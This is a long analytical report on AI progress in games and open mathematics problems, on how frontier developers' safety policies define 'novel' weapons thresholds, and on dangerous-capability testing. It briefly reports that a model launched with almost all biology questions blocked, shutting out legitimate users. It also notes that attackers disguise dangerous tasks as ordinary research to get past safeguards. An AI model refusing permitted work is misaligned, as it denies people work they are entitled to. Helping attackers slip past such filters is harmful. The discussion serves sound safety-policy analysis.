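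Building and checking such a model is useful beyond these games, so the replays are better evidence of general ability than the scores. But the replays can't show where the habit came from. A developer could have trained the habit on similar games, in which case it might be weaker in settings that look different. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. That is some evidence of transfer, though the game is a sequel and comes with written rules.

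The three explanations are compatible, and the evidence for memory handling is the most direct. The models have also clearly become better at working out unfamiliar games. The first scores on a different format, before developers have had time to train for it, would show how much of that improvement depends on practice with this one. Testers would need to let the models keep their reasoning from the start, so that a poor interface did not hide their ability.

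ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not call Astra AGI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI nevertheless used the 99.9% score to declare that the AGI era had begun. ARC Prize is cautious mainly because the test is narrow. Every game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, conditions that seldom hold in the real world.

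### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it is meant to measure the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not only known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself or its successors more capable.

A test that requires an idea nobody has had will be harder to score than an ARC-AGI-3 game. Each game has a winning state that a program can recognize, and at least two people had reached it before any model tried. Designers of the harder test can't collect a human baseline in the same way, and they will need a way to check answers they did not know in advance.

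## Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics already have the property ARC-AGI-4 needs, because people can check a proof that nobody knew in advance. They are also a strong test of how a system handles the unfamiliar, because the training data can contain the methods for a first proof but not the proof itself. But a problem can stay on a list of open problems long after someone has solved it.

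### Erdős problems that already had answers

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in scattered papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. In October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. That month, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025).

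On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 had found published solutions Bloom had missed, and that the researchers admitted their mistake. The search was useful, because *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) notes that mathematicians had wasted effort on Erdős problems with known answers. But it tested GPT-5's ability to search, and the answers it found were not new to the world.

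Others made the same mistake in good faith. On Christmas morning, two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, announced an AI solution to Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In January, Barreto and Price solved Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that AI is known to have solved alone with no earlier solution found. A forum member with a good record of finding earlier solutions had looked for one, but one could still exist.

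*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a community register of AI work on these problems. AI had produced about 60 solutions with little human help and no known comparable work, and about 25 more for which someone later found comparable work. So roughly three in ten of the solutions that first looked new had a counterpart in the literature. The share should be much lower for famous problems, because specialists would probably know if someone had solved one.

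### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid gives about $2n$ pairs, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance and then shrinking the grid. Two points on a grid of whole numbers are $\sqrt{m}$ apart if one is $a$ steps across and $b$ steps up from the other, with $a^2 + b^2 = m$. Some values of $m$ allow many such steps:

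| $m$ | Neighbours at distance $\sqrt{m}$ | Pairs in a large grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | About $2n$ |
| 5 | 8 | About $4n$ |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 | About $8n$ |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 | About $16n$ |

Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours but requires a much larger grid, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed $\delta > 0$, no sufficiently large set of $n$ points has $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

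The doubling comes from the way primes factor. If the grid point $(a, b)$ stands for the complex number $a + bi$, then 5 factors into $(2+i)(2-i)$, and 13 and 17 factor similarly. The model kept the set of primes fixed and replaced the numbers $a + bi$ with larger and larger number systems, in which one ordinary prime can split into many more factors.

Suppose a system of size $f$ gives $n = A^f$ points, each with about $B^f$ neighbours at distance 1, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed and greater than 1. The number of neighbours is then

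$$B^f = n^{\log B / \log A},$$

which is a fixed power of $n$, as a counterexample requires. If $A$ were 1,000 and $B$ were 2, the exponent would be about 0.1. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that an exponent of 0.014 is possible.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument and traced many of its ingredients to existing work. Number theorists already knew how to build the endless series of number systems, and had used similar ones for error-correcting codes and packing spheres. The new step was to let the number system grow without limit in this problem.

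Sawin explains in the paper that specialists could easily miss that step because any single larger number system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid. They had no reason to expect that a series of ever larger ones would help. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, had thought of letting the systems grow but found the idea "very scary". Most people who worked on the problem also believed the conjecture and probably spent their time trying to prove it.

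OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, not on this one in particular. That makes the result better evidence of general ability, but it doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the same paper that one success doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. That month, Google DeepMind reported that a different system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, about 2.5%.

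### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that use only polynomials to map points in space to other points. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Where it isn't zero, the function can be reversed nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, the whole function can be reversed, so no two points end up in the same place. In one dimension this is easy to prove, since a polynomial with constant slope is a straight line.

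In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions on social media. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with a proof checker. They report that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the function. With $s = 1 + xy$, the function takes the point $(x, y, z)$ to

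$$\big(s^3 z + s y^2(4 + 3xy),\;\; y + 3x s^2 z + 3x y^2(4 + 3xy),\;\; 2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z\big).$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ and $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Anyone can check this with a page of algebra.

Finding the function is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao points out in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that the determinant of a function like this could have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, all of which must cancel. The function's three components have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

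Mathematicians have since found a more natural way to understand the function, based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so three different inputs give the same output. But a small change to the cubic barely moves its roots, so near any one input it stays clear which root belongs to the linear factor, and the multiplication can be reversed.

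We also have to show that a suitable set of these factor pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. The objects are standard in algebra, so most of the novelty was in choosing and combining them. We can't tell from this later explanation whether Fable found the function the same way. The two-dimensional case is still open.

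### The Unique Games Conjecture

The other two results are counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many constructions. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

Suppose someone has to colour a large number of points. Each rule links two points, and for every colour of one point it allows exactly one colour for the other. If a colouring satisfies all the rules, one can find it easily by picking a colour for one point, following the rules from there, and starting again with another colour if they clash. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell cases where a colouring can satisfy, say, 99% of the rules from cases where no colouring satisfies more than 1%. That would mean no fast method exists unless a very large class of difficult problems is easy too.

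In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the conjecture also settles how well computers can approximate the answers to many other optimization problems. The proof comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean, so checking it does not depend on anyone's reading of the paper. Almost nobody had understood the proof when Aaronson wrote, a day after the release.

Proofs of this kind usually encode each colour as a long string of bits, so that a test reading only a few bits can detect most inconsistent colourings. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code". It was neither of the two codes she would have expected, and she called its construction recursive and alien. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to read it.

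Human researchers were getting closer by a different route. Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on September 11, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three days later, he and two students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that their proof also used a new code. The model is unlikely to have drawn on their work, since the rumours of its proof came before they posted theirs.

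The proof was part of a release of several hundred results. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day because of sign errors and corrected 14. Results without a Lean certificate are less certain, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) notes the repository's warning that some "could have issues".

### A search that has not produced a new idea

Work on elliptic curves shows how far AI can get with an old method. An elliptic curve is given by an equation of the form $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Its rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

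The record rank for an elliptic curve was 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted searches had since found curves of rank at least 30, 31 and 32. One participant estimated that he and others had examined about $10^{19}$ curves, of which three had a rank of at least 32. The claims are easy to check. The University of Zagreb's *Rank ≥ 32*, for example, lists 32 independent solutions for one of the curves.

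All the new curves came from the mathematician Noam Elkies's 2006 technique of cutting a carefully chosen surface into curves. One of the searchers, Samuel Li, has found several more suitable surfaces since August. But Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, thinks that settling whether ranks are limited will take "some kind of genuine new idea". No person or AI system seemed to have one by November, so this limit on what AI had achieved applied to people too.

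### Tests with a cut-off date

When a model fails to solve an open problem, testers often can't tell whether the problem was beyond the model or has no accessible solution. They can avoid this ambiguity by training a model only on text from before a chosen date and then asking it to make a discovery that people made later. The testers then know that an answer exists and roughly how people reached it.

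A more selective version would remove a single concept from the training text. For example, a developer could delete every mention of angular momentum but keep the physics of momentum and rotation, then see whether the model could learn to use the concept from a few examples. That would test how well the model takes in a new idea, which is easier than inventing one.

These designs require training a large model from scratch, which is expensive. An early cutoff date also leaves much less text to train on, so a failure may only mean that the model is weak. Later knowledge can also leak in through a modern introduction to an old book or a web page with the wrong date.

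It takes far fewer resources to use an existing model and choose discoveries made after its training data ends. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) collects recently solved problems of this kind, alongside a list of open ones. It moved four problems from the open list to the solved one because someone solved them in 2026, and removed another because its answer was already in the literature.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports an attempt at the unit distance problem made after OpenAI's announcement. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked without internet access, in a harness that carried partial results and failed attempts from round to round. After 15 rounds, the system had produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's proof. If Gemini's training data ended before May 2026, at least one model other than OpenAI's could find the idea.

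The developers chose this problem knowing that it had a solution, which is a hint. The way a tester presents a problem can matter too. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they made problems sound easier than they were.

A tester can also ask the model whether the problem has been solved. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude about the Jacobian conjecture days after the counterexample appeared and got a firm denial that any had been found. We would expect this denial if the counterexample was missing from the training data, but it doesn't prove that it was missing, since a model can also fail to recall something in its training data.

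### Recombination or new concepts?

Some researchers accept these proofs but doubt that they show much originality, because a system that knows a vast number of methods may only need to find the right combination. The texts in *Skill-Mix* were new in this limited sense, as combinations of known skills.

In Alon and colleagues, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take up $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

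$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without hints could try all $2^k$ possible sequences. This resembles the way Chollet measures priors, with an expert in place of the system, but it also counts time.

Gowers thinks the hints for the unit distance problem would be fairly short. They would tell the expert to look for a counterexample, generalize Erdős's grid, and let the number system grow while keeping the primes small. He guesses that the 2010s proof of a closely related result on distinct distances would need many more hints. AI may therefore have an advantage on problems that require wide knowledge and patience with unlikely approaches, as long as the hints are short.

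The formula also shows why search and originality are hard to separate. A system that can try a million sequences of hints needs about 20 fewer bits of hints, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. It could then find a proof that looks original to an expert who can try only a few sequences.

Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, is more impressed and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". The code in the Unique Games proof is a better candidate for a new concept, because a leading specialist did not recognize it. This was her first impression, though, and Lean can confirm that the proof is correct but not that its ideas are new.

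A new definition alone would prove little, since a short script can generate thousands of them. A better sign is that a concept helps with other problems. There is some evidence of this for the unit distance proof. Within weeks, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers, though it was people who saw that the idea had wider use. Recombination is enough to explain the unit distance result and probably the Jacobian one. Specialists still need to analyze the code of the Unique Games proof to determine whether recombination explains it too.

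This distinction is relevant to Benson-Tilsen's concern about controlling a mind that takes in ideas new to its makers. A new combination of known methods can surprise people, but they have the concepts to describe it.

### Answers that can be checked

Mathematics is unusual in that a single success is enough. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 500 attempts give it a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once. A proof checker can then pick out the correct proof. Without a reliable way to check, the user has 500 answers and doesn't know which, if any, are correct. Checkable answers also suit reinforcement learning.

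Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks of this kind and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. In METR's tests in November, its staff also found none of the models' proposed evaluations useful.

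Reviewers and METR's staff did score the work, so difficulty in scoring doesn't fully explain these failures. A more likely cause is that developers can't collect such judgments nearly as cheaply or as often as a computer can check proofs. AI has sped up research despite this gap. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. People can still choose the direction of the research while models do the parts that are easy to check.

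A check does not guarantee that a model will be reliable, either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and closely related question. Most of the errors involved reading images, so they provide little evidence about mathematical reasoning. But the results show that a model's best result can be a poor guide to how consistently it will perform.

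### Forecasts that failed

Several judgments made before these results did not last. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the Erdős episode as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "ever fuzzier". Seven months later, an OpenAI model solved one of Erdős's favourite problems. In April 2026 Bloom had listed that problem among the ten best, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within five weeks.

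Other statements were accurate when made but soon out of date. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) said that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough". In August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) appeared, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium Prize problems "yet" (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In September, OpenAI announced a proof of one, about the behaviour of fluids.

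Gowers made a better forecast in May, when he bet that progress was not about to level off and that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians could not dismiss as easier than they had seemed. The Unique Games proof fits that forecast and counts against an idea he had considered at the time, that AI's advantage might be limited to problems with short hints, such as finding counterexamples.

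## What safety thresholds mean by "novel"

Developers use "novel" in their safety policies mostly to describe weapons and cyberattacks, but they seldom say who these must be new to. The answer affects which tests can show that a model is dangerous.

### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that reaches a threshold would pose meaningfully more risk with the existing safeguards, so the company has to upgrade them. Setting the level in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has an impressive new model, that the model's abilities are acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that most developers' policies contain such thresholds.

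The consequences of crossing a threshold differ between companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The framework does not yet define a standard for these Critical safeguards, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it does.

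Anthropic's policy has become less binding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause if it could not have adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Crossing a threshold still calls for stronger protections, but the company no longer commits to pausing if they aren't ready.

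### Uplift depends on the baseline

Most thresholds for weapons are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available resources. To measure uplift, a developer has to choose a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI.

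The choice of baseline can change the result a great deal. Suppose 10% of beginners can repair an antique clock with the resources of 2021, 35% can do it with the AI models already on sale, and 40% can do it with a new model. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points measured against the 2021 baseline but only 5 points against the current one. If a developer compared each release only with the one before, six releases that each added 5 points would all look harmless, although together they had quadrupled the number of successful beginners. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Anthropic chose one for a similar reason, to see how much risk the current generation of models creates, but admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

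A company may still use a moving baseline when it decides which safeguards are enough. Google may count a release as adding little risk if another public model is equally capable and has weaker protections. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

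Uplift measures what the user gains, so it doesn't depend on whether the task is new to the system. If the clock's repair manual is in the training data, a model can recite it to a beginner who could never have found it, and the beginner can then repair the clock.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to be the latest. It has one threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons and another for "novel" ones, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards.

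A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Specialists already know how to make them, so the knowledge the model provides is new only to the user.

The novel threshold concerns models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic imagines a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes make three of these terms more precise:

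- "A small number" of specialists means, for example, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapon must be able to cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

The weapon has to be new to the world, but the expertise, which hundreds of specialists already have, only has to be new to the team. Some of that expertise is probably unpublished and therefore new to the system too, but Anthropic does not require this. A model could cross the threshold largely by recalling specialist literature, if the team no longer needed the specialist.

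Anthropic plans at least the same standard of protection for both thresholds, including automated filters that block dangerous requests, but for novel weapons it applies that standard to a wider range of uses. It recommends a stricter standard to the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to reliably bypass the safeguards of a model at the novel threshold or to cause catastrophic harm with a stolen copy.

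### How Anthropic's wording changed

The upper threshold has changed twice since March 2025.

| Version | Who receives the help | What the model contributes | Scale of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | A substantial improvement in their ability to develop weapons | No separate level |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significant help in making or obtaining weapons and using them | Far beyond COVID-19 |
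| 3.3 (May 2026) and 3.4 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | A substitute for that specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In version 2.1, a model could reach the threshold through a new weapon, but also by greatly speeding up existing processes or lowering technical barriers. Anthropic's working definition was that a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could come close to a world-class state weapons programme. The threshold also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

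Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limited both thresholds to chemical and biological weapons and introduced the labels "non-novel" and "novel". But its definition of the novel threshold mentioned only the kind of team and the scale of the damage. Version 3.3 added novelty to the definition and specified the obstacle the model must remove. The changelog for version 3.4 lists no further change to either weapons threshold.

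ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes Anthropic's view that the May change only clarified what the company had already meant. Anthropic also believes its earlier arguments that a model fell short of the threshold would still work under the new wording. This is plausible for arguments about missing skills, but less so for an argument that a weapon would not be destructive enough, because the required damage fell from "far beyond" COVID-19 to about the same level. The required contribution, however, rose from significant help to replacing a specialist.

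The May change raised the requirement rather than just clarifying it, at least for models that help experts a lot without replacing them. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the novel threshold, but that without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Under version 3.0, that kind of help could have met the threshold if the weapons involved were destructive enough.

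### OpenAI's known and novel threats

OpenAI also separates known threats from new ones. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A model connected to laboratory equipment is also Critical if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention, even a known threat if it is regulated.

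This division combines the user's skill with the threat's novelty, which leaves out experts who want to make known weapons faster. A model that helped only them would not meet the High definition, which concerns novices, or the Critical one, unless it automated the whole process. Anthropic covered this case in version 2.1 with its clause about speeding up existing processes, but versions 3.3 and 3.4 lack it. The gap may matter little if most help for experts also benefits novices, but it matters more if the help is useful only to someone who already has a laboratory and can use it.

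OpenAI uses novelty in another way when it decides which risks to track. A risk has to be "net new", meaning that someone using tools such as those of 2021, without frontier AI, could not bring about the outcome. An attack that is entirely familiar to specialists still qualifies if AI makes it possible at a new scale, at a lower cost or for a new kind of attacker.

In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attack strategies when given only a broad goal. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Another attacker may already know about it, so it is new to the defenders but not necessarily to everyone. OpenAI considers such attacks especially serious because they are unpredictable and scarce.

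On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as Critical because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws. OpenAI may soon change these definitions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

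### Google's threshold does not mention novelty

Google's framework, which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift in "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Neither definition requires a new weapon or a specific scientific ability.

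| Threshold | New to the user? | New to the world? | New to the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Yes | No | Not required |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Yes | The weapon, but not the expertise | The weapon, but not the methods |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Yes | No | Not required |
| OpenAI Critical, new threat developed by an expert | Yes | Yes | The threat, but not the methods |
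| OpenAI Critical, automated production | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Not required | Usually | The flaw or strategy, but not the methods |
| Google, weapons | Yes | Not required | Not required |

None of the three companies mentions novelty to the system in these definitions. The definitions involve it only indirectly, where they require a threat to be new to the world.

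### When recall is enough

For a known threat, a model can be dangerous without solving any problem new to it. It only has to recall the right information and explain it well enough for the user to act on it. Some help with known threats requires more than recall, for example when a user's equipment differs from the published description. But a model that could only recall information might still cross Anthropic's non-novel threshold or OpenAI's High threshold.

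A score based on novelty would miss this danger. Suppose a tester sets 100 harmless laboratory exercises that the training data describes and 100 that require a method it doesn't contain. The systems A and B, which could both break into a company's network in the earlier example, get these results:

| System | Familiar exercises | Unfamiliar exercises |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 |
| B | 90 | 5 |

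If both systems perform about as well on dangerous material as on the exercises, B is the greater risk for known threats, because it can guide a novice through far more of the published procedures. Yet A would outscore B by eight to one on a test of unfamiliar exercises. Removing leaked questions would make the result misleading in the same way, because memorization, which spoils an ordinary exam, is part of the ability that a test of help with known weapons is meant to measure.

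### When recall is not enough

No system can recall the complete design of something that nobody has designed. For new threats, the 90 familiar exercises therefore overstate the risk from B, which fails almost everything that requires a new method. They understate the risk from A, because A's score of 50 doesn't reflect its ability to solve nearly as many unfamiliar exercises.

A familiar test can also understate the risk if, like some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, it accepts only the published answer.

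But new results don't always require new methods. Pottery glazes provide a harmless example:

| | The system knows the method | The system has to work out the method |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone has made it before** | A glaze from a published recipe | A workshop's secret glaze, which the system has to reconstruct from a finished pot |
| **Nobody has made it before** | A new shade, made by blending two published glazes in the usual way | A glaze with an effect that no known technique produces |

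The new shade is the important case for safety policies. A weapon that is new to the world might need an entirely new idea, or only an unusual combination of known methods, like the one that disproved the unit distance conjecture. So a developer should not assume that a model falls short of the "novel" threshold just because it has never produced an original concept.

Anthropic's current wording, which is about whether the model can replace an expert, fits this point fairly well because many experts do most of their work by combining methods they know. A tester still has to find out which parts of that work depend on recall and which require judgment about something unfamiliar.

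### Should thresholds ignore how a system gets there?

One view is that a threshold should depend only on the outcome. Google's weapons threshold comes closest to this view. An attack harms its victims just as much whether the model recalled the method or invented it. A threshold that counted only original work would also lead to disputes over whether a dangerous answer was original, and outsiders can seldom settle those disputes without access to the training data.

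For some abilities, a company can observe the outcome directly. A model reaches Google's critical level for AI research once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. OpenAI's comparable threshold includes a "lagging indicator", which a model meets by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. A company can apply these measures without explaining how the model sped up progress, but it learns that a model has crossed the threshold only after the acceleration has begun.

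When a threshold concerns a weapon, developers cannot wait for the outcome and have to predict it from harmless or incomplete tasks. The prediction depends on how the model solved those tasks. If it recalled the answers, its success is good evidence that it can help with other published procedures, but weak evidence that it can help develop something new. So an outcome can define the threshold, but developers still have to consider the model's method when they judge whether it has reached that threshold.

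Outcomes are also harder to estimate when they have no precedent. Suppose one model raises the chance of a known kind of $1 billion accident from 1% to 3%, and another raises the chance of an unprecedented $100 billion accident from 0.01% to 0.03%. Both add $20 million in expected damage, so a threshold based on expected harm would treat them the same. But past accidents give some basis for the first estimate, while the second could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Google derives its critical levels from the main paths to harm that it can foresee, so it has no scenario in which to test for a threat that nobody has thought of.

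How a model reaches a result also matters for safeguards. A developer can list known threats and block requests about them. Anthropic keeps a confidential list of specific abilities that concern it, but no such list can name a weapon that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The company therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which also shut out many legitimate users.

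Anthropic took protective measures against novel weapons even though it had judged that the model fell below the threshold for them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues from this decision that the two thresholds don't give developers enough guidance. It proposes keeping them as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks in developing a weapon. This would suit models like Mythos 5, which can help experts substantially without replacing them. But some bottlenecks, such as finding a published method, mostly require recall, while others, such as choosing which untested design to pursue, require judgment about something new.

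Developers already rely on evidence about that kind of judgment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic based its decision about the novel threshold mostly on people's assessments of the model's ideas, technical guidance and strategic judgment. OpenAI has also started to use automated tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, and another that grades the novelty of the model's methods separately from their accuracy.

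## Testing for dangerous abilities: recall, transfer and discovery

Developers test for dangerous abilities by giving models harmless tasks that require similar abilities. Some tasks only require the model to recall published information. Others require transfer, which means applying known methods to a case that is new to the model. The most demanding tasks require a discovery that is new to the world.

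| What the task requires | Example in biology | Example in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Answering a question about published research | Reproducing a published flaw in a program |
| Transfer | Working out why an experiment failed | Finding a familiar type of flaw in unfamiliar code |
| Discovery | Designing something nobody has made | Finding a new mathematical weakness in an encryption method |

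### Questions about biology

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions. WMDP-Bio, a widely used set, covers harmless facts related to dangerous ones. A good score does not always show knowledge, because the wording of the options can reveal the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. For their own tests, they removed the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone.

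The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 279 questions that a web search does not answer, 172 of which include images. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical laboratory problems such as finding out what went wrong in an experiment. The leading model in 2025 did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

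A question that a web search can't answer isn't necessarily new to the model, because the training data may include hundreds of papers and forum posts that each contain part of the answer. A high score on such questions is good evidence that a model can give practical advice, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled the advice or worked it out, a difference that matters little for known threats.

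### Novices with and without AI

A model's score doesn't show how much it helps a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured that by comparing novices who could use several leading models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each.

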